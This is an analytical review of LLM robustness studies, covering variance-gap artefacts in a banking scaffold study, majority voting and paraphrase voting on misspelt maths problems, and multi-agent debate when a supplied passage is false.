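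To see what the residuals do, treat the fitted surface near xₙ as a flat plane. Let J be the matrix of its slopes, which contains the change in each score per unit of each stressor. If all four scores have equal weight, the search gives approximately

observed stress = xₙ + G rₙ, where G = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ.

Hoffman (2010), in *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation*, uses a more general form of this formula to reconstruct atmospheric temperatures from satellite measurements of radiation. The reconstruction is a blend of the true state and a prior guess, plus the measurement error multiplied by a gain matrix. The banking study uses the designed stress as both the true state and the prior guess, so the blend equals the designed stress, and only the amplified error is added to it.

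The total variance of observed stress is the designed variance, plus the variance of the correction G rₙ, plus twice the covariance between the two. If the residuals are unrelated to the designed stress, the covariance is zero, and the gap between total and designed variance equals the variance of the correction, which can't be negative. Under the study's statistical model, the errors average zero at every stress level, so a positive gap should be expected from any scaffold whose scores respond to stress and contain some noise.

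Economists face the same problem when they estimate, for example, how much employers' effects on wages vary. *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains that the variance of noisy estimates overstates the variance of the true effects, especially when the noise is large compared with those effects.

An example with one stressor and one score shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the score falls by 0.5 per unit of stress, the designed stress has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the residuals are noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then G is −0.5/(0.25 + 0.05) = −1.67, and the correction has a standard deviation of 0.167. This raises the variance from 0.032 to 0.060, a gap of 0.028, even though the response is only a straight line plus noise.

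The sign of the gap also depends on the penalty. The paper defines a second version that pulls each reconstruction toward the average stress instead of the prompt's own designed stress. With the same λ, that version would reduce the variance in the example to about 0.001 and make the gap −0.031, so the same scores would be labeled "fragile". The experiments use the first version, which requires knowing the designed stress of every prompt. That value is unknown for prompts from real users, so the proposed router would need another penalty.

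A confidence interval that lies entirely above zero doesn't rule out noise as the cause of the gap. De la Chica and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrap, recalculating the gap on 500 random resamples of the data. Each resample contains the same noisy scores, so noise inflates its gap too.

### The gaps follow the fit errors

If residuals cause the gap, scaffolds with larger residuals should have larger gaps. The paper reports the typical size of the residuals for every scaffold and score. The "mean fit error" below is the average of each scaffold's four values, and the next column gives the sum of their squares.

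| Scaffold | Mean fit error | Sum of squared fit errors | Jensen gap | Gap divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 1.70 |
| Debate | 0.113 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 1.46 |
| Meta-adaptive | 0.115 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 1.45 |
| Hierarchical | 0.116 | 0.058 | 0.087 | 1.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.129 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 1.43 |

The five scaffolds rank in the same order by gap as by fit error, except that flat and debate swap places by a margin of 0.0007. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely in only 5 of the 120 possible arrangements. For the four scaffolds that make several calls, the gap is a nearly constant multiple of the squared errors.

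Noise could also easily produce gaps as large as the published ones, because with λ at 0.05 the correction can multiply a squared residual by as much as 1/(4λ) = 5. The flat scaffold's higher multiple might come from steeper or shallower slopes in its fitted surface, or from real structure, but five scaffolds are too few to tell.

The threshold of 0.01 is easy to meet. At these multiples, a scaffold counts as antifragility-compatible once its typical fit error exceeds about 0.04 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, and all 20 of the study's fit errors are at least 0.077.

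The gaps may not be only noise, because a residual can also reflect real differences. Two prompts with nearly the same designed intensity can differ in their text. One Banco Norte variant, with a conflict intensity of 0.152, contrasts contained volatility with severe market losses, while the published description of another, at 0.159, mentions no contradiction. A scaffold's responses to these two prompts might differ for good reason, and the correction would register the difference. The ensemble's large residuals could likewise reflect a real diversity of views among its three analysts.

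### Clean prompts in the designed spread

The designed variance of 0.186 is itself larger than it should be. De la Chica and colleagues write that the stressed prompts define the expected distribution of stress. The variances of the four stressors add up to

0.18² + 0.20² + 0.16² + 0.18² ≈ 0.13,

or slightly less once values outside the range from 0 to 1 are cut off. To get 0.186, one has to include the 50 clean prompts, with all their intensities at zero. They make up one eleventh of the data, and the squared means of the four stressors add up to 0.810, so the pooled variance is

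(10/11) × 0.130 + (10/121) × 0.810 ≈ 0.186.

The figures for individual stressors support the same conclusion. Applying the published increases in standard deviation to the pooled data gives a gap of 0.078 for the flat scaffold, close to the reported 0.079, while applying them to the stressed prompts alone gives 0.068.

More than a third of the designed variance is therefore the distance between clean and stressed prompts. That distance also inflates the polynomials' published fit, so among the stressed prompts the exact intensities predict the scores less well than the fit suggests. For the flat scaffold, whether a prompt was clean or stressed would alone account for roughly half of the variance the polynomials explain.

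Pooling doesn't explain why the gaps are positive. The search can't assign a clean prompt an intensity below zero, so it can only move clean prompts toward the stressed ones, which probably makes the gaps smaller. But the published gaps don't isolate the spread among stressed prompts, which a system learning from stress would have to use.

### Two definitions of the observed spread

The paper describes the observed variance in two ways. In the formal definition (Equation 21), it is the variance of the output of a second polynomial, which smoothly maps designed stress to observed stress. In the description of the experiment (Section 4.5), it is the variance of the reconstructed stress vectors.

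Fitting a map averages out corrections that are unrelated to the designed stress. If the gaps came entirely from noise, the map would almost exactly reproduce the designed stress, and the gap under the formal definition would be close to zero. A map with 17 coefficients per stressor, fitted to 550 responses, would capture only about 3% (17/550) of the noise variance by chance. The ensemble's gap would then shrink from 0.098 to about 0.003, well inside the resilient range.

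The close match between gaps and fit errors suggests that the published numbers were computed from the reconstructed vectors. Publishing both versions would be an easy first check, because any gap that remained after smoothing would be harder to attribute to noise.

### Controls that could separate signal from noise

Another check needs no new model calls. It keeps the designed intensities and the fitted polynomials but shuffles the residuals among the stressed prompts, moving the four scores of each response together. It then adds the shuffled residuals to the predictions, reconstructs the observed stress and computes the gap, repeating the whole procedure a thousand times. The shuffled data have residuals of the same size but no link between a residual and its prompt. If the real gap is no larger than the gaps from the shuffled data, it only measures how large the residuals are.

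Repetition would show how much of each residual is random. The judging could be repeated as in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, which scored 200 instances per task ten times each. Repeated judging alone might reveal little in the banking study, because its judge is supposed to be deterministic. Sunkavalli found one essay judge that gave identical marks on every repeat at temperature 0. Even a judge with perfectly repeatable scores may mark two equally good reports differently because of their wording.

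Each scaffold would therefore do better to write several new responses to every prompt. Averaging the scores of ten independent responses cuts the variance of the random part to a tenth. If the flat scaffold's gap of 0.079 were entirely random, it would fall to about 0.008, below the threshold. Averaging would not remove a consistent reaction to particular prompts. The repeats would also provide an estimate of the noise variance, which statistical corrections need. *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX* (2026) applies one such correction to product experiments. SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation) adds further noise in steps, tracks how the result changes and extrapolates back to zero noise.

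Antifragility in Taleb and West's sense would be easier to test directly, without reconstructing anything, because the fitted polynomials already predict each score at any combination of stress levels. One could average the predictions over the stressed prompts and subtract the prediction at the average stress level. A positive difference would suggest that quality benefits from uneven stress. Testing the claim about future learning requires a different experiment, in which all five scaffolds learn from stressed prompts in the same way and are then tested on new prompts to see whether those with the largest gaps improve the most.

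## Voting ensembles on misspelt mathematics problems

A school mathematics problem has one correct answer, so an ensemble can choose an answer by counting votes and a program can check it. This makes voting easier to test than in the banking study, where the ensemble merged three reports and scored lowest under stress. The usual method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning from one model and returns the most frequent final answer. Every sample starts from the same misspelt text, so the benefit of voting depends on how the typo changes the probability of each answer.

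### What voting does to a gap

Suppose five voters each answer correctly with probability p, independently of one another. At least three of them are right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If a single call is right on 70% of clean questions and 60% of misspelt ones, a majority vote over five independent calls raises these figures to 83.7% and 68.3%, but the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If the model starts at 95% and 90%, the same vote gives 99.9% and 99.1%, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to less than 1. When a single call is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, for example from 40% to 31.7%.

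When a question has many possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. A typo that halves the lead therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same reliability.

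A typo can also change which answer is most common. Consider again the misspelt baker problem, in which 48 rolls are baked and 30 are sold. Suppose that with clean text, 60% of samples give the correct answer, 18, and 25% give 48, which leaves out the sale. With the typo, 35% give 18 and 45% give 48. The typo lowers the accuracy of a single call by 25 percentage points. A vote among thousands of samples would almost always be right on the clean text and almost always wrong on the misspelt one, because adding votes only makes the vote more likely to select the most common answer.

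A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) implies that, as more voters are added, a majority vote's error rate on a benchmark approaches the share of questions that a single voter usually gets wrong. With unlimited voting, typos therefore raise the error rate by the share of questions they change from usually right to usually wrong, minus the share they change the other way.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports experiments by Chen and colleagues showing that accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. For example, if single calls are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, average accuracy rises from 67.5% with one vote to 69.9% with five, then falls toward 50% as more votes are added.

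### Why 32 votes can count as two

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A vote that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Let c be the correlation between two votes on the same question, measured across the benchmark. The variance of the average of K votes combines K such variances with K(K − 1) covariances of c·p(1 − p) each, which gives

Var(share of correct votes) = p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)c] / K.

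If each vote is correct with probability p and any two votes have correlation c, the variance of the fraction of correct votes approaches zero as votes are added only when c is zero. When c is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)c. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this limit to argue for checking the reasoning itself instead of counting answers. K correlated votes give the same variance as K/[1 + (K − 1)c] independent votes, a number that never exceeds 1/c.

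The correlation is positive even though the software draws each sample separately, because all the samples answer the same question. A confusing question makes them all likely to be wrong.

In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many independent votes repeated samples are equivalent to, using GSM8K and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their data, 32 samples were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes. Qwen2.5-7B was right 79.2% of the time with single samples and 81.9% with a majority vote of 32, while the formula for independent votes predicts 100.0% for the majority vote. A newer reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached the equivalent of 2.5 independent votes.

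These figures describe the spread of the vote share, so a third sample may still help. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues' stopping rule gives 6 to 10 samples for the first three models and 14 for the reasoning model. Their correlation also doesn't account for which wrong answer a sample gives, although wrong votes do the most damage when they are for the same answer.

Wrong answers often coincide, even across different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judge models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

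### Typos, punctuation and up to 25 votes

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested whether voting protects against such inputs. They used Agent Forest, a form of self-consistency that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its "agents" are separate samples that never communicate.

The study tests six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), the mathematics part of MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and MultiArith (simple arithmetic word problems). Each model answered every question 25 times per condition. Alavi and colleagues then split the answers into groups to simulate smaller ensembles.

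Three of the five perturbations insert random punctuation marks into the questions, at intensities of 10%, 30% and 50%. The fourth, R²ATA, puts keyboard-style typos in important words to make models fail. The fifth, WikiTypo, replaces words with misspellings that people made in Wikipedia edits.

Averaged over all models, benchmarks and conditions, accuracy rises from 0.658 with one sample to 0.727 with five and 0.774 with 25. So about 60% of the gain comes from the first four extra samples. The gap to clean accuracy, calculated here from the study's results for each benchmark, doesn't shrink:

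| Perturbation | Gap with 1 sample (points) | Gap with 25 votes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, 10% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Punctuation, 30% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Punctuation, 50% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| R²ATA typos | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| WikiTypo misspellings | 8.1 | 8.7 |

All five gaps grow by less than a point, and the 25-vote figures come from a single ensemble per question. The paper's summary table reports a WikiTypo gap of only 7.0 points at 20 votes, but three of its entries for Gemma-3-4B repeat figures that belong to the Qwen models. Recalculating those entries gives a gap of 8.6 points.

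The WikiTypo average combines very different results across benchmarks. With 25 votes, the misspellings lowered scores by 18.9 points on GSM8K, 10.8 on MATH, 5.5 on MMLU and none on MultiArith, where all six models scored 100%. Alavi and colleagues conclude that noise affects the easier benchmarks less, although GSM8K is one of them and had the largest drop. They don't explain why MultiArith scores didn't fall. Perhaps the misspellings changed few of the words that matter in its short problems.

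On GSM8K, the results for individual models follow the voting arithmetic closely:

| Model | Clean accuracy, 1 sample | WikiTypo gap, 1 sample (points) | WikiTypo gap, 25 votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.1% | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.9% | 26.7 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 16.4 | 25.2 |

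Voting narrows the gap between clean and misspelt accuracy for the four models that score above 80% without voting, and widens it for the two that score lower. It raises Mistral-7B's accuracy on clean questions from 42.8% to 73.2%, because the right answer only has to get more votes than any single wrong answer. On misspelt questions, Mistral-7B reaches only 48.0% with voting.

Adding more votes seems unlikely to shrink even the narrower gaps much further. Gemma-3-4B scores 67.2% on the misspelt questions with ten votes and 67.4% with 25. If the right answer were still the model's most common one on many of the questions it missed with ten votes, fifteen more votes should have raised the score more.

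Alavi and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to a "consensus paradox", in which the noise pushes most samples into the same mistake. The plateau supports this explanation, but they don't report how the votes were distributed, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of correlated errors from the other effects of voting. Their program for extracting answers may also account for some of the errors.

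### Janet's ducks

One published failure shows how much damage misspellings can do. In the original GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four to bake muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. She therefore sells 9 eggs for $18.

The WikiTypo version changes "She eats three" to "The eats three", and the muffins are now baked "por heir friends every days Width four". Several of the replacements are real words, so a reader can't find them all by checking a dictionary. The sentence about breakfast has lost its subject, and little now connects the four to the eggs.

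The model's errors follow from the corrupted text. Its answer has the ducks eating three eggs and treats the four as a number of muffins, which it leaves out as irrelevant. It therefore calculates that 13 eggs sell for $26. The mistake about who eats breakfast doesn't change the total, since those three eggs are gone either way. Missing the link between the muffins and the eggs makes the answer $8 too high.

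Alavi and colleagues misread the problem too. They comment that Janet should sell all 16 eggs without subtracting any for breakfast, which would give $32 instead of the correct answer of 18 printed above the example.

A patient reader can probably still reach 18, since all the numbers are intact and "remainder" suggests subtracting something from the total. But these misspellings are much more severe than two swapped letters in "trays". The study reports no check of whether people could solve the misspelt questions, so it's unclear how many of them preserve the original meaning.

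The paper shows only one output for this problem. If most of the 25 samples failed to subtract the muffin eggs, the vote would have returned 26. If the wrong samples misread the problem in different ways, the correct answer, 18, could still have won with less than half the votes.

### Flipped answers and a missing control

Alavi and colleagues report both accuracy and an attack success rate, which they describe as the share of correct answers that become wrong after the perturbation. For WikiTypo, this rate typically stays above 10% even with 25 votes.

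The printed formula doesn't match that description. It divides the number of wrong answers on the perturbed questions by the number of clean questions the ensemble solved, so it also counts questions the ensemble had already got wrong when they were clean. Mistral-7B with 25 votes gets 18% of the clean MATH problems right and 88% of the misspelt ones wrong. The formula would give a success rate of 4.9, although the paper says the measure lies between 0 and 1. Presumably the calculations follow the description in words.

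Even the version in words counts some flips that the perturbation didn't cause, because a model that solves a clean question once may fail it on the next try. For single samples, the expected share of right answers that turn wrong on a clean repeat is (1 − p)(1 − c), with p and c as in the variance formula. Yu and colleagues measured p and c at about 0.79 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, which gives a share of 8.6%. The Bonn study has no comparison between clean runs, which would have measured this background rate.

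The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Of 14 effects that stood out when compared with repeated sampling of the original prompt, 12 did not stand out when compared with ordinary paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference.

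Background flips can't explain all of the WikiTypo result. With 25 votes, average accuracy falls 8.7 points from 80.8%, so at least 10.8% of the correct answers became wrong. For punctuation, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2% to 5%, and some flips above that minimum may be due to chance.

The missing control also makes it harder to interpret the finding that the attack success rate hardly changes as votes are added. Larger ensembles should change their answers by chance less often, so a steady overall rate could hide a growing effect of the noise. The rate does fall on GSM8K and MultiArith but stays roughly level on MATH and MMLU.

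The study also concludes that five to ten samples largely neutralise punctuation noise. This seems to conflict with the steady attack success rate, but much of the difference comes from what is being compared. With the heaviest punctuation, one sample scores 65.2% on average and 25 votes score 76.4%. One sample scores only 68.8% on clean questions, so by that comparison voting more than makes up for the loss. The attack success rate instead compares ensembles of equal size, and 25 votes score 80.8% on clean questions.

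The rise from 65.2% to 76.4% is a reasonable argument for paying for more samples, but it doesn't mean the ensemble is less sensitive to punctuation. For a strong model, the gap between scores with and without added punctuation can also close. With 25 votes, Qwen3-14B scores 93.4% on GSM8K with or without the heaviest punctuation. Mistral-7B's gap on the same benchmark grows from 9.0 points to 11.4.

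### Voting across different wordings

If a wording misleads most samples, one remedy is to vote across several wordings. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this self-consistency over paraphrases (SCoP) in *Paraphrase and Solve*. The model rewrites the question K times and answers each version N/K times, and all N answers go into a single vote.

In one of their examples, most samples made the same error. Jenna has four roommates, and the household splits a monthly electricity bill of $100. Asked for each person's yearly share, GPT-3.5 answered $300 in 80% of samples because it divided by four and left out Jenna. Only 15% gave the correct answer, $240. When a paraphrase said that Jenna lives with four other people, 95% of samples were correct. With the original wording, the majority answer would still have been $300 however many votes were added.

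Rewording is a gamble, though. On GSM8K, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the share of correct samples by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested different numbers of paraphrases while keeping the total at 40 answers. The results for GPT-3.5 with plain paraphrasing were:

| Wordings used | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | MATH | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
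| Original only | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| One paraphrase | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |

Using a single paraphrase lowers the score by about 4 points, while voting across eight raises it by 0.5 to 3. Zhou and colleagues argue that good paraphrases concentrate the samples on the right answer while bad ones mostly scatter them over many wrong answers, so the good ones dominate the vote. Raising the temperature alone did not bring a comparable gain.

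The improvements are modest for tests of about 300 questions, and paraphrasing requires model calls beyond those for the 40 answers. The paper emphasises much larger gains on "hard" problems, defined as those on which at most half of the original samples were right. On these, GSM8K accuracy rises from 24.5% to 39.4%. Because the problems were chosen by the baseline's failures, any second attempt would look better on them, including another run of the baseline. Accuracy on the remaining GSM8K problems must have fallen, because the gain on the hard ones alone would have raised overall accuracy by 4.7 points instead of 3.0.

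*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared SCoP with plain voting on seven mathematics benchmarks, allowing six calls for each method. With a context of 8,000 tokens, SCoP scored 1.5 and 1.4 points lower than plain voting for two Qwen3 models and 0.3 higher for a distilled Llama model. With 16,000 tokens, it scored lower for all three, by 1.1 to 4.7 points. However, the paper's version of SCoP uses one call to paraphrase the problem and five to answer that single paraphrase. This repeats the condition that failed in 2024 and doesn't test a mixture of wordings.

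Lin and colleagues got better results by rewriting the question only when repeated samples disagreed. This method misses errors that the samples share, because two identical wrong answers end the process before any rewriting. They also found that rewriting can shorten a brief, clear question so much that it loses a necessary condition.

Other studies keep the question fixed and vary the instructions. Yu and colleagues gave each of eight samples a different prompt template, such as algebra or estimation. The correlation between votes fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, and its average on GSM8K fell from 0.48 to 0.31. But average accuracy in each subject area changed by no more than 2 points. Less correlated votes help only if the right answer overtakes a wrong one, and a weaker template can make its votes less accurate as well as less correlated.

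Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, found much the same on 50 olympiad-level problems. Mixing four solution strategies among eight votes gave 38 to 40 correct answers, against an average of 39.3 for one standard prompt. Nitarach attributes this to the votes already being uncorrelated, but that claim rests on a faulty calculation. The formula estimates both accuracy and correlation from the votes on a single problem, so with N votes it always returns −1/(N − 1) unless all are right or all are wrong. For eight votes that is −0.143, the value the paper reports. The error doesn't affect the scores, but the scores alone don't show why mixing strategies failed to help.

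Results outside mathematics are more favourable. *DAIL* (2023), which applied an early version of the idea to text classification, did clearly better than self-consistency on two datasets and about equally well on a third. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that voting over altered inputs beats voting over repeated samples. Voting may not be necessary, since six of seven models in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did better on factual questions when they wrote several paraphrases and then gave one answer with all of them in view.

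These studies show that rewording a problem can keep some errors from recurring across answers, but none of them starts from misspelt mathematics problems. With a misspelt problem, the model has to paraphrase the same text that misleads it. If it rewrites Janet's problem so that four is the number of muffins rather than eggs, every answer to that paraphrase will probably leave out those four eggs. Eight separate paraphrases would help if most of them restored the correct meaning, or if the incorrect ones led to answers that differed from one another.

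In Zhu and colleagues' clean-up test, a single rewrite recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on GSM8K, which is somewhat encouraging. A direct test could compare repeated samples of the misspelt text with a mixture of paraphrases, using the same number of calls for each. It could also run both methods on clean questions and count how often the wrong answers coincide.

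## Debate when the supplied passage is false

Many systems give the model a passage found by a search tool and ask it to answer from that. If the passage is false rather than just misspelt, careful reading won't recover the right answer, so the model has to remember the answer and trust its memory over the text. Debate seems well suited to this, since one agent can argue for the passage and another for what the model remembers. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the Zhou and colleagues who studied paraphrasing) tested this on five models in *When to Trust Context*. How well debate worked depended heavily on its length and on which agents could read the passage.

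### A census in the wrong year

The questions come from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which pairs 1,294 questions with passages and changes the answers in the passages by small to absurd amounts. One question asks in which year a census recorded a population of 35 in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The correct answer is 2006. One altered passage gives 1966 and another gives 2106, with everything else unchanged. Iran did hold a census in 1966, so a reader who doesn't know the village has little reason to doubt that date. The year 2106 is obviously wrong, but a reader who notices this may still not know the correct year.

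A single model call often repeats the error in a false passage. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the false passage's answer 61% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without a passage. Models followed a passage less often when its error was larger and when they were more confident in their own answer.

Zhou and colleagues used 600 test items, half with true passages and half with false ones. The false passages gave a year that was off by 20, 40, 60, 100 or 200 years, with 60 items for each size of error. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right year exactly.

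The model's own knowledge limits what any scaffold can achieve when the passage is false. Without a passage, GPT-4o answers 50% of the false-passage questions correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo answers 32%. The study's ideal baseline, which trusts every true passage and ignores every false one, still has a robustness gap of 49 points on GPT-4o, so much of the loss comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

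### The procedures

Three of the procedures involve no debate. In few-shot answering, the model receives four solved examples along with the passage and the question, all in a single call. In Self-Ask, the model writes and answers a sub-question before it gives its final answer. In self-criticism, the model answers, lists the faults in its answer and then revises it.

Judged debate starts from two answers, one based on the passage and one from memory, and assigns an agent to defend each. After one, three or five rounds, a judge reads the question, the passage and the transcript and picks an answer.

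In open debate, three equal agents read the passage, answer, and then see each other's answers for up to five rounds. The debate stops as soon as they agree, and if they never agree, a majority vote decides the answer. All three are copies of one model at temperature 0, so they may often agree before any debate. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Zhou and colleagues propose an asymmetric debate. A defender reads the passage, while a critic sees only the question and argues from memory that the passage is misleading. Over six rounds, a judge repeatedly rules on whether the passage is reasonable, and the last ruling counts. If the judge finds the passage reasonable, the system returns the answer the model gave with the passage in view. If not, the system returns the model's answer from memory, or abstains if the model's confidence in that answer is below 0.90. For most models,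 confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. These probabilities aren't available for the Claude models, so Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 more answers from memory and counted how many matched the first.

### True and false passages compared

In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct answers with true passages and the second is the percentage with false ones.

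| Procedure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 99.3 / 42.3 | 98.7 / 43.0 | 99.7 / 16.3 | 99.3 / 9.0 | 98.7 / 9.7 |
| Self-Ask | 97.0 / 31.7 | 97.0 / 45.3 | 98.0 / 21.7 | 95.0 / 14.7 | 98.3 / 23.7 |
| Self-criticism | 91.7 / 22.3 | 95.0 / 22.7 | 93.3 / 22.0 | 96.7 / 12.3 | 95.0 / 25.0 |
| Judged debate, 1 round | 70.0 / 57.3 | 61.7 / 50.3 | 55.7 / 26.3 | 36.7 / 24.0 | 56.7 / 35.7 |
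| Judged debate, 3 rounds | 96.0 / 45.7 | 98.7 / 30.0 | 94.7 / 21.7 | 83.3 / 14.0 | 92.3 / 28.3 |
| Judged debate, 5 rounds | 96.0 / 45.3 | 99.3 / 24.7 | 97.0 / 21.0 | 90.3 / 17.0 | 93.3 / 25.7 |
| Open debate | 97.3 / 44.3 | 98.0 / 47.3 | 98.7 / 29.7 | 98.3 / 20.3 | 98.7 / 22.3 |
| Asymmetric debate | 94.7 / 54.5 | 91.0 / 47.9 | 95.3 / 49.9 | 95.7 / 29.7 | 95.0 / 28.4 |

For all five models, judged debate does worse on false passages after five rounds than after one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drops the most, from 50.3% to 24.7%, ending 18 points below a single few-shot call. That 18-point gap is nearly five standard errors if the items are independent, but they may not be, because the test has 300 false-passage items and ClashEval has only 200 year questions.

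GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 partly break the pattern. GPT-3.5's score on false passages falls to 14.0% after three rounds but recovers slightly to 17.0% after five. Both models also score much higher after five rounds than with few-shot answering, where they almost never resist a false passage. For models that weak, showing a judge the remembered answer may be enough to help.

The asymmetric design works best on Claude Haiku 3.5, where it triples the few-shot score on false passages and roughly matches the 48% that the model gets from memory. On Llama 3.3 it scores 28.4%, compared with 35.7% for one round of judged debate. One round of judged debate also scores 2.4 points higher on Sonnet, although Zhou and colleagues describe their asymmetric design as the best on false passages for that model.

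### Why one round looks robust

With GPT-4o, a judge that ignored every passage would score about 50% whether the passages were true or false. It would have no robustness gap, but it would also get no benefit from the passages. One round of judged debate moves partway toward this, scoring 15 points higher than few-shot answering on false passages and 29 points lower on true ones. With GPT-3.5, the judge hardly uses the passages, scoring 36.7% on true ones when memory alone gives about 32%.

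Blind distrust of the passage doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's result, though. Suppose the model also remembers the answer to half of the true-passage questions. On those, both debaters defend the same correct answer, so the judge is always right. To reach 70% overall, the judge must choose the passage's answer on 40% of the other half and the answer from memory on 60%. If it chose the answer from memory equally often when passages were false, it would get 60% of the remembered half right, or 30% overall. It scored 57.3%, so the debate must have helped it separate some true passages from false ones. Perhaps the debaters argue better for correct memories than for wrong ones.

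That score is also higher than the supposedly ideal baseline's 50%. One reason may be that a false passage can still contain a clue. An error of 100 or 200 years leaves the last two digits intact, so a model could guess 2006 from 2106. With errors of 200 years, a single GPT-4o call was right 61.7% of the time with the passage and 50.0% of the time from memory.

### Why more rounds favour the passage

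Longer debate reduces accuracy most when the passage's error is small. When the passage is 20 years off, Sonnet's accuracy falls from 46.7% after one round to 15.0% after three and 3.3% after five. When it is 200 years off, accuracy falls only from 56.7% to 46.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges overlook small inconsistencies as they try to reconcile the two sides.

The debater defending the passage also has more to cite. It can quote the village's name, the population and the year, while its opponent can do little more than repeat 2006 from memory. Neither can look anything up, so further rounds mainly add detail on the passage's side without showing whether the year is right. The same imbalance helps when the passage is true, and Sonnet's accuracy on true passages rises from 61.7% to 99.3% over the five rounds.

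In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured how much a second round of debate adds when three GPT-5.5 agents judge whether a text supports a claim. Second-round arguments were typically very close in meaning to what the agents had written in the first round. An agent's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with being correct.

Agreement at the end of a long debate is weak evidence that the answer is correct. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, and debate made unanimous wrong answers more common.

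Length alone can't be the whole problem, because the asymmetric design runs for six rounds and still does fairly well on false passages.

### An agent that hasn't read the passage

If every agent reads the false passage, they all share its error, much as voters in an ensemble all read the same misleading typo. A critic that hasn't seen the passage gives a first answer uninfluenced by it. When the critic answers 2006 and the defender, which has read the passage, answers 1966, the judge has two answers from different sources.

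The critic isn't fully independent of the defender, because it reads the defender's arguments from then on and is the same model, with the same gaps in its memory. It is also instructed to call the passage misleading whether or not it is, so its objection is no evidence that the passage is false. Only the remembered answer and any reasons the critic can give for it are useful.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, put a number on the benefit of unequal information. They treat each agent's error as a weighted sum of one part from shared evidence, with weight ρ, and another from private evidence, with weight 1 − ρ. If the parts are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between two agents' errors is

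ρ² / [ρ² + (1 − ρ)²].

The correlation is 1 when all the evidence is shared and 0.5 when half is. The formula leaves out errors that agents share because they are the same model, so the real benefit should be smaller.

In their experiment, three GPT-5.4-mini agents answered 375 forecasting questions from a prediction market. Accuracy was 77.9% when all the agents saw half of the documents and the rest were divided among them, compared with 75.7% when every agent saw everything, a difference of about eight questions. Three repeated runs of the divided version averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A third round of discussion brought accuracy back down to 75.7%. Accuracy was only 70.4% when the agents didn't exchange reasons.

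*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that is closer to the ClashEval design, built for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. One agent starts from retrieved documents and a challenger starts from memory. Giving the documents to all agents lowered the share of exactly correct answers on all six benchmarks, by 6.8 points on one that requires combining several facts and by 0.8 to 3.4 points on the others. Each benchmark had 500 questions, so the smallest loss is only four questions.

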